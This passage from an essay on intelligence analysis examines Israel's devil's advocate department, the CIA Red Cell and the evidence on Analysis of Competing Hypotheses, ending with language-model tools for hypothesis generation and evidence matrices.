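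The department also made mistakes. In November 2006 it wrote that Syria was secretly doing nuclear research and development but was still at an early stage. Syria had nearly finished building a reactor, which Israeli aircraft destroyed the following September. A major in Aman's technology section was the first to put the possibility of a reactor in writing. He was afraid of looking ridiculous, so in January 2006 he circulated his theory as material for brainstorming, labelled "outside the box", and presented it as a kind of *ipcha mistabra*. He suggested searching for buildings near the Euphrates, and imagery analysts found the right one within months.

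An accepted form for unpopular arguments can therefore protect a specialist who takes such an argument seriously, even when the official devil's advocates miss it. The case also weakens a claim in the book's introduction, where Sternberg and colleagues write that there is no culture of review without an institution of review, because people naturally defend their own thinking. The major and his commander questioned the accepted view from inside the research division, and they knew the subject more deeply than a small office covering the whole region could be expected to.

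*Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the book from INSS, an Israeli security institute, describes how repeated criticism from a permanent office can sour its relations with analysts until they stop including the critics in their discussions. The critics then know less about current work, and their papers get worse. The reviewer also reports that many estimates are too vague to attack because they mix several arguments or don't commit firmly to any. Although the department exists to challenge the hierarchy, it depends heavily on the head of Aman. According to the book, it was more effective when he trusted its chief.

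### The warnings of September 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, sent thousands of fighters into southern Israel. The official estimate had been that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet. The review department's head had disputed this four times in the preceding three weeks, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a Channel 12 television report. He did so in written notes on 21 and 26 September, in a speech at an annual strategic assessment session on the 26th, and in a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence on the 27th.

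He claimed that Hamas would soon start "a confrontation with Israel". He reasoned that Hamas saw the strategic situation turning against it, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. In the passages that Channel 12 quoted, he did not mention a mass invasion, a date or a method of attack, so a reader who believed him might still have expected rocket fire rather than an invasion.

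The account comes from a letter the officer wrote on 3 December 2023, when he had an obvious interest in showing that he had given warning. His superiors could easily check the dates and the notes, so he probably did not invent them. He wrote that the notes went to "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon". We therefore know who received them, but not whether any minister or general read them or what they thought of them.

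An advocate can fail to see a danger or fail to persuade anyone of it, and people often confuse the two. The department saw the danger of a confrontation but failed to persuade others. Nothing in the officer's quoted reasoning suggests that he saw the invasion coming.

Others in the service did see it. Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, had obtained Hamas's invasion plan, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall", more than a year before the attack. Ynet reports that a general ordered preparations based on the plan at a General Staff meeting in July 2022, but that no action followed. Ynet also reported, in *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*, that Major General Shlomi Binder, who later ran the Operations Division, was never briefed on it. In the weeks before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, known as "V", emailed senior intelligence officers to warn that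 Hamas was determined to carry out the plan and that the plan no longer existed only on paper. A lieutenant colonel answered one of V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me", according to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research centre.

V was an authentic dissenter with specific evidence, and superiors dismissed V too. Lawfare describes other junior staff with similar experiences, including soldiers watching the border who reported Hamas fighters practising how to disable security cameras. So the department's role as official contrarian can't be the only reason its notes were poorly received. The authentic dissenters who did better than appointed ones in the experiments were equals in their groups, with far more standing than a sergeant writing to colonels.

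The department's head had an argument about why Hamas might attack soon, and V had evidence of how it would do so. The argument and evidence together would have made a much stronger warning, but somebody had to combine them, as in the hidden-information experiments. A standing advocate's office could be well placed to do that, but only if it sees the raw reports and junior analysts know they can write to it directly.

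Official inquiries have since described how the prevailing belief affected the way officers read warnings on the last night. Army investigators found five warning signs, which intelligence officers explained away mainly because similar things had happened before, Ynet reported in *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. One sign was that a number of Israeli SIM cards became active in Gaza. Agents of the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, discounted this because about as many had been activated in the same period a year earlier, according to the summary it published in March 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). The army's report also concluded that the 2021 war had encouraged Hamas instead of deterring it, according to DW. Military intelligence sources told The Jerusalem Post that the main failure, at every level, was not considering a mass invasion at all.

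These findings cover the estimate and the handling of evidence, but not what anyone did with the department's notes. In *October 7 was not an accident*, Yehoshua reports a complaint by the commander of Unit 8200 that the army had not asked the most important questions. In March 2025 the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was still refusing a state commission of inquiry, which could have examined what ministers read. Individual blame is also in dispute. According to Swan (2026), in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*, the army dismissed the officer in September 2026 over failures that allegedly included calling detailed warnings "completely imaginary". He replies, in court files that Ganot (2026) describes in *'Targeted killing'*, that the army is punishing him for much wider failures.

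Another weakness was that the devil's advocate worked in Aman, while the Shin Bet had the main responsibility for warning of war from Gaza, as Lawfare explains. Attempts to establish similar review inside the Shin Bet had failed, according to the history of the review department.

The September notes did not describe an invasion, but they might still have helped if the recipients had believed them, because a vague warning can change how people read later evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officers on the last night thought there was a 1 percent chance of an attack, and that the signs they saw were five times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. Those signs should have raised their estimate to about 5 percent. If the notes had already persuaded them that the chance was 5 percent, the same signs should have raised it to about 21 percent, which might well be enough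 for a commander to wake the border garrison.

### The American alternative

American officials considered a permanent advocate after the same 1973 war and decided against it. Marchio traces the argument through internal memos. Some officials thought role-playing would push the advocate towards ever more extreme positions. One asked what policymakers should do with a contrary view that the service had no grounds to accept. George Carver, who oversaw the officers in charge of national estimates, pointed out that majorities are sometimes wrong but not always. Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, thought the advocate should serve the analysts rather than the president, by reminding them of what they might have overlooked.

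The proposal that reached the director in February 1975 was a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate only when a paper was unusually important, plainly controversial or likely to do serious damage if wrong. Marchio found no sign that the director ever acted on the proposal.

The CIA created a standing unit only after another failure. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, director George Tenet ordered the agency to set up the Red Cell, a small group that would think unconventionally and write papers to provoke thought, without claiming to give the agency's authoritative view. One paper from March 2003 considered what might follow if Saddam Hussein accepted exile. The Red Cell's mandate is looser than the Israeli one because it can pick a neglected question without opposing a particular estimate. Marchio calls the unit a success but gives no count of papers that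 corrected an estimate or changed a decision.

The Red Cell already existed when US agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that the agencies had not used their methods for challenging shared assumptions, such as red teams and devil's advocates. In a reform law that year, Congress made the new Director of National Intelligence responsible for alternative analysis, and a 2007 directive made it part of the standards for analysts. A presidential commission on the Iraq failure went further in 2005 and called for a formal system of contrarian analysis whose staff would be "licensed to be troublesome". It insisted that contrarians should not simply take a harder line than the official estimate, as it thought the 1976 rival team had done. On Iraq, a useful advocate would have had to argue that the danger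 was smaller than the agencies believed.

### Whether the role becomes a ritual

The political scientist Richard Betts set out the classic objection to a standing advocate in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He accepted that some possibilities need a spokesman because nobody in the service believes in them. In 1973, for example, almost nobody believed the Arabs would attack. But he doubted that an official advocate would do much good. When someone has to object every time, colleagues learn to hear the objection out and carry on as before. Leaders may even become more confident, because they assume that somebody has examined the alternatives.

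Supporters can reply that the value of a dissent lies in its reasons. The reports Kashi found in 2003 would have been equally good evidence whoever pointed them out. The Israeli history makes a similar case, arguing that the department succeeds when it creates competition over how to interpret the evidence, because analysts who expect a challenge will examine their own assumptions more carefully. That could happen without the department ever winning an argument, which makes the claim plausible but very hard to test.

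The reply is weaker when the advocate has no new evidence. In March 1998 the department argued that if Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon without an agreement, attacks on Israel would fall substantially, at least for some years. The research division expected them to rise. The department reasoned that Hezbollah and Syria would not want to risk an achievement they had sought for so long. Aman's leaders discussed the paper and rejected it, and critics repeatedly faulted the department for having no reports to support it. Attacks along the border did fall after the withdrawal in 2000. But Even and colleagues admit that the department was much better at analysis than at persuasion. They add that people get used to warnings too, which is close to Betts's point.

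One way to keep a devil's advocate from becoming a ritual is to use it rarely. The veterans believe that formal opposing papers carry weight because the department writes so few, and the American compromise of 1975 would have restricted the advocate to the most consequential estimates. Another way is to require analysts to answer objections in writing, so that they can't merely sit through them. The Egyptian case suggests that someone must also enforce this requirement, which in practice means the head of the service, whose own estimate is often the one in question.

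### What the record can show

The department's known cases can be set side by side, although this is a collection of remembered episodes and not a sample.

| Question | Department's view | Outcome | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks after leaving Lebanon, 1998–2000 | They would fall | They fell for several years | Useful to a prime minister already set on leaving |
| Hezbollah's anti-ship missiles, 2003 | Hezbollah probably had them | It had them | None before the attack |
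| Syria's nuclear work, 2006 | Early research | A reactor close to completion | None known |
| Egypt's stability, 2010 | Protest more likely than analysts thought | Revolution | None known |
| Survival of Syria's President Assad, 2011 | He would survive | He held power until December 2024 | None known |
| Gaza, September 2023 | A confrontation soon | A mass invasion | None known |

The department did rather well on substance, but its veterans selected the first five cases, and they warn that each account gives only one side. Even the successes have flaws. A second paper on Lebanon, from 1999, predicted that Hezbollah would not act against the northern border at all after a withdrawal, but Hezbollah abducted soldiers there in October 2000. The veterans accept that they may have been right about Assad for the wrong reasons, because Russian and Iranian intervention helped to save him.

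A few famous successes could also come from luck. Suppose the department wrote three formal opposing papers a year for 15 years, or 45 in all, and that the official estimate was wrong in a fifth of those cases. An advocate who automatically reversed every estimate would have opposed 9 wrong ones. To show insight, the department would have to do better than that, and nobody outside can tell whether it did without a list of all its papers.

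The table also omits false alarms, in which the department warned of a war that never came, though over fifty years there have very likely been some. They matter because acting on warnings is worthwhile only if it prevents more damage than all the precautions cost, including those taken after false alarms. If reinforcing a border for a month costs 1 unit and would prevent 200 units of damage in an attack, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack that month exceeds 0.5 percent. Warnings that proved right only one time in 20 would then be well worth acting on, although commanders would have to put up with 19 false alarms for each real attack. Even and colleagues argue that the department needs to be right only a few times to justify its negligible cost. Its payroll is negligible, but most of the cost comes from the precautions, and a warning has no benefit unless they are taken.

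Single failures are also poor guides because different failures can suggest opposite lessons. The major who suspected the Syrian reactor had earlier thought that Iraq probably had an active nuclear programme and that Libya did not, and he was wrong both times. Analysts learned from Iraq not to build too much on circumstantial evidence, and from Libya not to treat a lack of evidence as reassurance. A devil's advocate role designed in response to one of these failures would have pushed analysts in the wrong direction in the other case.

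A disaster that happens despite a devil's advocate does not prove that the advocate is useless, because the errors an advocate prevents leave no disaster to investigate. Israel had a review department when its intelligence failed in 2023, and the CIA had a Red Cell when its analysis failed in 2002. To judge whether such offices help, historians would need to know how often similar services fail without one, but services differ in too many other ways for a simple comparison.

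A service could produce better evidence itself. Before the outcome is known, the department and the official analysts could each record a probability for the same precisely worded event. They could also record who received the department's paper, who replied and what decision followed. The service could also choose at random which of its important estimates get an opposing paper, then compare their accuracy with that of the rest. Wars are too rare for this to work quickly, but analysts also make many smaller forecasts, about elections, weapons tests or troop movements, that can be checked within months.

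## Comparing hypotheses in a matrix: the method and its trials

A permanent devil's advocate can challenge only the estimates it has time for, and colleagues can discount its papers because objecting is its job. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is meant to provide the same benefit with one analyst working alone. The analyst gives each explanation, including neglected ones, its own column in a matrix and must compare it with every item of evidence, even if nobody in the service believes it or argues for it. If this works, it would cost less than employing an advocate.

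Intelligence services in the United States and Britain teach the method, and the CIA's primer calls it highly effective when there is a lot of data to absorb. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the primer cites no evidence for this claim.

### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer devised ACH for intelligence analysts working on particularly difficult problems. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

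1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything that ought to be visible if a hypothesis were true but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark it as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
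4. Reword, add or combine hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove hypotheses. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if they were wrong or planted by the enemy.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
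8. Name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

Step 3 departs furthest from how people normally work, which is to look for evidence that fits a favourite answer. That amounts to working down a single column of the matrix. Heuer has analysts work across a row, asking how well one item of evidence fits every hypothesis. He illustrates this with an invented matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein has no diagnostic value because he might not do what he says, so the statement fits every answer. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

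Step 5 contains the scoring rule. In the version that services now teach, the analyst rates each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) but adds up only the negative numbers. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which a hypothesis with four ratings of +2 and one of −2 scores −2. A rival with three zeros, a +1 and a −1 scores −1, so it ranks higher even though hardly anything supports it.

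Heuer defends the rule by arguing that anyone can list plenty of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas one solid contrary fact may be enough to reject it. This is sound when the fact would be nearly impossible if the hypothesis were true. A suspect who was in prison on the night of a burglary did not break in, however well the other evidence fits. But as Mandel and colleagues point out, intelligence evidence is rarely so decisive. Most contrary evidence only makes a hypothesis less likely, so analysts also have to weigh the supporting evidence.

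Heuer called the count a rough ranking and wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He told analysts who disagreed with their matrix to look for a factor they had left out of it.

### A worked example with four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle whose answer can be calculated. A fictional region has four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. The analyst's government has captured a random inhabitant and given him a truth serum, so his answers are reliable. The analyst knows each tribe's size and how common each of 12 characteristics is among its members, and has to judge which tribe the man belongs to.

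The table shows the percentage of each tribe that matches him on each characteristic. Where he lacks a characteristic, it shows the percentage who also lack it.

| The captive | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is under 40 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Uses social media | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Speaks Zebin | 50 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Is employed | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Does not practise a religion | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
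| Is not from a large family | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Was not educated to age 16 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Does not have high social status | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Speaks Zimban | 75 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| Has no political affiliation | 25 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| Wears traditional clothing | 75 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Does not have fair skin | 75 | 50 | 60 | 40 |

Bayes' rule is the standard method for combining such figures. For each tribe, the analyst multiplies its share of the population by all 12 percentages, and compares the four results. This treats the characteristics as independent within each tribe, a simplification the researchers also made. For example, if the region had 100 million inhabitants, 30 million would be Conda, and about 256 of those would match the captive on all 12 characteristics.

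| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| People per 100 million who match on every point | 46 | 82 | 256 | 171 |
| Probability by Bayes' rule | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| Probability if the tribes were equally large | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| ACH score | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

Conda is the most likely tribe. ACH has no rule for how unlikely evidence must be to count as inconsistent, so whoever scores the matrix has to choose one. The last row uses one reasonable rule, which gives −2 for a match of 10 percent, −1 for a match of 25 percent and 0 for anything higher. Under this rule, all four tribes score −7. They also tie if every minus counts equally, because each tribe has five negative scores. The last two rows are illustrations and were not part of the experiment.

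The tie arises partly because the count leaves out base rates, meaning how common each possibility is before any evidence is considered. If the tribes were equally large, Acanda would be the most likely answer, with a probability of 36 percent. Because only one inhabitant in 20 is Acanda, the actual probability is 8 percent. Psychologists call the failure to account for base rates "base-rate neglect."

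The matrix also leaves out mild evidence. Over the first ten characteristics, the differences between Acanda and Bango cancel out exactly, as do those between Conda and Dengo. Only clothing and skin colour separate the tribes within each pair, and no tribe's figure for either is low enough to get a minus. Together these two items make the captive's profile 2.25 times as likely for a Conda as for a Dengo, which outweighs Dengo's larger population. Although these two rows determine the answer, an analyst following step 4 might well delete them as too weak to matter.

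A different cut-off can make the ranking worse. An analyst who also gave −1 for a match of 40 percent would lower Dengo's score to −9, which would break the tie but rank the second most likely tribe last.

Analysts can also agree about the evidence and still reach opposite conclusions, because they set different thresholds for scoring an item −2 rather than −1. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against hypothesis B. An analyst who scores those three as −2 gets −5 for A and −6 for B, and prefers A. An analyst who reserves −2 for overwhelming evidence scores the three as −1, gets −5 for A and −3 for B, and prefers B.

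Heuer's chapter contains the beginnings of a better method. He suggests that in some cases analysts could write in each cell the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. This produces the first table above, and the analyst then only needs to multiply each hypothesis's probabilities together with its base rate.

A cruder fix keeps the minuses but adds the base rates as a thirteenth row, with −2 for a share of 10 percent or less and −1 for a larger share of up to 25 percent. Acanda then scores −9, Bango −8, and Conda and Dengo −7 each. The two leading tribes are still tied, but the other two are now in the right order.

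### Results from 50 intelligence analysts

Mandel and colleagues gave the puzzle to 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to work through the eight steps. The others, the control group, used whatever approach they liked and took the course afterwards. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) later examined the notes that both groups wrote while solving the puzzle. Some of its counts leave out control analysts whose notes were unclear or incomplete.

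| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Used base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Ranked at least two tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Named Conda as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Final conclusion agreed with the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

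The ACH group had a larger error, measured against the probabilities from Bayes' rule, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a slight benefit to a substantial harm. Both groups did poorly. Ignoring the evidence and answering 25 percent for every tribe would have given an error of about 0.13.

ACH users were much better at judging which evidence was useful, but this did not improve their probability estimates. In the control group, analysts who rated the evidence well also tended to give more accurate probabilities. Among ACH users there was almost no such link. Mandel and colleagues speculate that the method makes analysts think carefully about each item across all the hypotheses, but gives them only a crude sum for combining the items. The worked example fits this explanation, since a careful analyst could fill in every cell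 correctly and still get a four-way tie.

The result for base rates is more troubling, because about half the untrained analysts used them and hardly any of the trained ones did. Heuer's steps do not mention base rates, and an analyst who has just filled in 48 cells may feel that the matrix already contains all the available information. People often neglect base rates with or without ACH, but here the training seems to have suppressed a good habit that many analysts already had.

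The experiment is better evidence that ACH failed to help than that it made the final answers worse. Much of the ACH group's extra error came from probabilities that added up to far more than 100 percent. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's answers to total 100, the gap between the groups shrank to 0.01. The two groups were also about equally bad at ranking the tribes by likelihood. Even the evidence that ACH failed to help is limited, because the analysts' answers contained very little information about which tribe was likelier. The researchers acknowledge that this made a difference between the groups harder to detect.

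A defender of ACH could also say that the analysts didn't really use it. Only 5 of the 25 followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe, while 19 counted supporting evidence as well. Only one applied the rating scale consistently. Dhami and colleagues accept that they studied the method as people practise it, and they call for tests of it as Heuer designed it. But following the rules strictly would not obviously have helped with this puzzle, and a service that trains its staff in ACH will get the method as practised. Even the British defence ministry departs from Heuer in its handbook, where it tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and then add up all the scores, including the favourable ones.

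### Other trials

Most earlier experiments tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) gave 24 people evidence in stages, which first supported one hypothesis and later another. Dhami and colleagues report that ACH reduced bias in participants with no experience of analysis, but not in those with some. The experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with, so there was less to correct. ACH did not make either group more willing to switch hypotheses. With only 24 people across four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect or produced a false one.

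In another small study, Gregorio Convertino and colleagues (2008) had nine groups of three students use a collaborative version of ACH. All the groups showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in groups whose members began with similar beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the study cannot show whether the method helped. It suggests that filling in a matrix together does not replace having members who actually disagree, which fits the experiments on authentic dissent.

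Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives, according to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020). Enide Maegherman and colleagues (2020) had similar results with 191 law students, who read about a suspect and chose which further evidence to collect. Students trained in ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias both preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and the two groups ended up with similar views of his guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

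Karvetski and Mandel designed their own experiment to answer the complaint that the tribe puzzle was too tidy. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence resembled real intelligence reports. A suspect might be "likely" to be a street artist according to a background check, while two informants, each graded separately for reliability and credibility, made claims of their own. Participants had first assigned a probability to each of these words and grades, so the researchers could work out what each person's own numbers implied.

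This design measures whether people's answers are consistent with each other, but it can't measure accuracy because the suspects have no true identity. ACH didn't make answers more consistent. In both groups, the probabilities people gave for the two possibilities added up to more than 100 percent, and their estimates stayed much closer to 50 percent than their own reading of the evidence justified. The six cases formed three pairs in which the same evidence pointed in opposite directions, so a consistent person would have given mirror-image answers. Answers within a pair differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

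Worthless evidence also affected the matrix scores. If a participant considers an informant's claim no better than a coin toss, the claim should count equally for both hypotheses. But Karvetski and Mandel estimate that such evidence shifted the ACH scores about 32 percent as far as perfectly reliable evidence did. Participants apparently marked a claim of "gang member" as consistent with that hypothesis, whatever they thought of the informant. A method that has people rate only whether evidence is "consistent" with a hypothesis makes this mistake easy.

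Karvetski and Mandel also summarise a separate experiment in which they and Daniel Irwin asked people acting as analysts to give probabilities before and after using ACH. The probabilities were less consistent with one another afterwards and no more accurate than a control group's. Participants also tended to treat two perfectly correlated items as separate pieces of evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Real analysts face the same danger when several reports trace back to a single informant, because each report has its own row in the matrix and one person's mistake can count several times.

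The layout of the matrix may itself be a problem. In an experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university, people who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than people who saw Heuer's layout or plain text. Putting hypotheses in rows lets people read across all the evidence on one hypothesis, which Heuer wanted them to stop doing at step 3. The task had only two hypotheses and the participants were mostly young students, so the result needs repeating with analysts.

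A companion study cast doubt on whether analysts have the bias that ACH is meant to correct. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, none of whom had to follow ACH's rule, 66 percent weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis. Another 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence and 15 percent only on contrary evidence. Nearly everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, as they should have. Among those who relied only on contrary evidence, which is the strategy ACH prescribes, only about a third did. That group had only about nine people, so the exact proportion means little.

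*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgments and may make them worse, though parts of it might help. The review discourages intelligence services from requiring the method. Mandel co-wrote the review and several of the trials, so the review is not an independent check on his results. But Lehner, Whitesmith and Maegherman, who worked separately from him, also found little benefit.

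### The case for keeping it

Some assessments are more favourable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking intelligence analysis* (2006) reports that Robert Folker, an air force sergeant, found in a January 2000 comparison that ACH offered a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Stephen Coulthart reviewed 12 structured techniques in 2017 and wrote that ACH "had a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call that conclusion unwarranted, because the studies available at the time were small, often lacked a proper control group and almost never measured accuracy. They are right about those studies; Lehner's, for example, had 24 participants, too few to support a confident verdict either way.

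Supporters also value the matrix as a record. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say structured methods aim to improve teamwork and document the reasoning, as well as reduce bias. Heuer wrote that the matrix leaves an audit trail and lets colleagues who disagree find the exact cell they disagree about. None of the trials properly tests these benefits, but the record would be useful even if accuracy stayed the same. For example, a manager who finds that an estimate rested on one informant can go back and check that informant.

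However, a record is useful only if it shows how the analyst actually reached the conclusion. In the 50-analyst experiment, 9 of the 25 people using ACH gave a final answer that did not match their own matrix. Heuer would have told them to find the factor missing from the matrix and add it. Otherwise, anyone who consults the matrix later will get the wrong idea of how they reached their answer.

The most common defence of ACH is that the experiments are artificial, because real analysts do not have exact percentages, a truth serum or a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why ACH should help with unclear problems when it doesn't help with a clear one. The graffiti cases, which involve vague words and doubtful informants, support that reply.

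It does not completely refute the defence, though. Heuer argued that people cannot hold several hypotheses and a mass of evidence in their heads at once. The tribe puzzle had 12 items and fitted on a page, and each graffiti case had only three. A matrix might still help someone with 200 reports to sort, and services that require ACH should have tested this already.

The trials also provide almost no evidence about step 1, because nearly all of them gave participants the hypotheses. Heuer's best example is a hypothesis that analysts did not take seriously. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication of a test in the near term. Heuer argues that ACH would have made analysts consider whether India was planning a test and hiding the preparations. They would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see any evidence of hidden preparations. If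 not, the lack of evidence was no reason to rule out a test.

He was writing with hindsight, and an analyst who had never thought of Indian deception would not have given it a column. Heuer himself cites research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. Still, in Israel before October 2023, a blank column headed "large-scale attack" might have prompted someone to collect the relevant reports. For now, it is sensible to keep the list of hypotheses and the search for missing evidence, and drop the count of minuses.

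### What reduced analysts' errors

Mandel and colleagues got a much larger improvement by applying simple arithmetic to the analysts' finished estimates. They began by making each person's probabilities add up to 100 percent. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, a total of 120. Subtracting 5 points from each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25, the closest set of figures with the right total. This correction alone reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing each figure by the total is simpler and reduced the error slightly more, to 0.13.

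Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts then brought the error down to 0.09. Together, the correction and the averaging removed 61 percent of the original error. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts, so an intelligence service would not need a large panel.

The 61 percent is less impressive than it sounds. The first correction only brought the analysts to about the level of someone who answered 25 percent for every tribe. Averaging also tends to pull scattered answers towards the middle, and the researchers found that it reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. But the analysts did know something, which showed once averaging had partly cancelled out their individual errors. Their average scored 0.09, better than the uninformed 0.13, and it ranked the tribes more accurately as the group grew, while averaging random answers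 did not improve the ranking.

Averaging works less well when everyone makes the same mistake. In the before-and-after experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, group averages were more accurate before people used ACH than after, and the gap widened as the groups grew. ACH may have pushed people towards a shared error, such as counting the same evidence twice. If so, a service that plans to average its analysts' estimates should be especially careful about giving them all the same faulty procedure. The same concern applies to averaging the verdicts of several judges in an AI debate.

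An intelligence service can also use its past forecasts to correct new ones. Mandel and Alan Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, meaning that events they called likely happened more often than they had said. Moving the forecasts further from 50 percent removed much of this bias. To take invented numbers, if events that a unit rates at 70 percent happen 85 percent of the time, its readers should treat a new 70 as an 85. This correction requires the service to record numerical probabilities and check them against events. If a unit's analysts were overconfident, their forecasts would need to move toward 50 percent instead.

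In 2018, Stastny and Lehner reported on a classified prediction market inside the US intelligence community, where analysts forecast events and could see the combined forecast of all participants. They found that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts had reached in the usual way on the same questions. The analysts in the market were also learning from each other, so the study does not isolate the effect of averaging, but it is a more realistic test than the tribe puzzle because the questions were about real events.

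Training can help analysts take base rates into account. In a 2015 experiment by Mandel, analysts judged the probabilities of two opposite possibilities and then chose between them. Only 53 percent consistently chose the one they had just called more likely. After a short course in Bayesian reasoning, 83 percent did. The course taught them to draw trees that divide a population into groups and count the people in each, as with the matching Conda in a region of 100 million. These trees start with the size of each group, so the base rate is hard to overlook.

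Other researchers have tried giving analysts more freedom instead of more steps. CREATE, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, funded tools to help groups reason together. As part of the programme, Jennifer Stromer-Galley and colleagues compared a flexible set of aids with a stricter sequence of steps and reported in 2021 that the flexible version improved reasoning. The strict version was not ACH, since it had no matrix and let people use supporting evidence to rank the hypotheses. The study measured the quality of reasoning rather than the accuracy of answers, so it gives a reason to try flexible tools but does not show that they would have helped people solve the tribe puzzle.

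### Language models and the matrix

Language models can fill in thousands of cells, so the tedium of doing it by hand is no longer a practical objection to ACH. They can also help generate the hypotheses. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 988 cases from documents such as research papers and accident reports, removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to propose explanations worth investigating. Another model compared the proposals in pairs, and three of the 15 models ranked above the hypotheses drawn from the original experts' documents.

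Zhong and colleagues also gave the models structured analytic techniques, the family of methods that includes ACH. The effects varied by model, so a technique that helps one may not help another. Proposals were judged on qualities such as breadth and grounding in the facts, not on whether their explanations proved correct.

In *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin propose a forecasting system that fixes part of Heuer's scoring. A language model first lists signs that would distinguish one outcome from another. It rates how strongly each sign points to or away from each outcome, from −1 to +1, and how clearly each of ten news articles shows the sign. The program multiplies these ratings and adds up the results, giving more weight to signs whose ratings differ widely between outcomes. Evidence that supports an outcome therefore raises its score, and evidence that fits every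 outcome equally has no effect.

The formula still ignores base rates, because it has no term for how common each outcome is. The planned evaluation could hide this weakness, since its main results cover only questions where the status quo changed, such as when a peaceful pair of countries turned violent. A program that always predicted change would get all of those right, and one that used base rates sensibly would get little credit for it. Aperstein and colleagues plan to report results for the other questions separately, and those will matter just as much.

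The draft gives no full results yet. It also says the controlled trial by Dhami and colleagues showed that ACH reduces bias when people apply it rigorously, but they reported mixed findings. In one version of the system, a separate model argues for each outcome and another model chooses the winner. This would bring back the advocates that Heuer's matrix was meant to replace. Running both versions on the same questions, along with a model that answers directly, would show whether the advocates add anything to a well-scored matrix.

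## Setting a rival team against the official estimate

A matrix helps an analyst compare explanations, but one person still fills in every cell based on their own reading of the evidence. In competitive analysis, two teams study the same evidence separately and each write a report. They then exchange drafts and meet to criticise each other's work, and someone decides what the final estimate will say.

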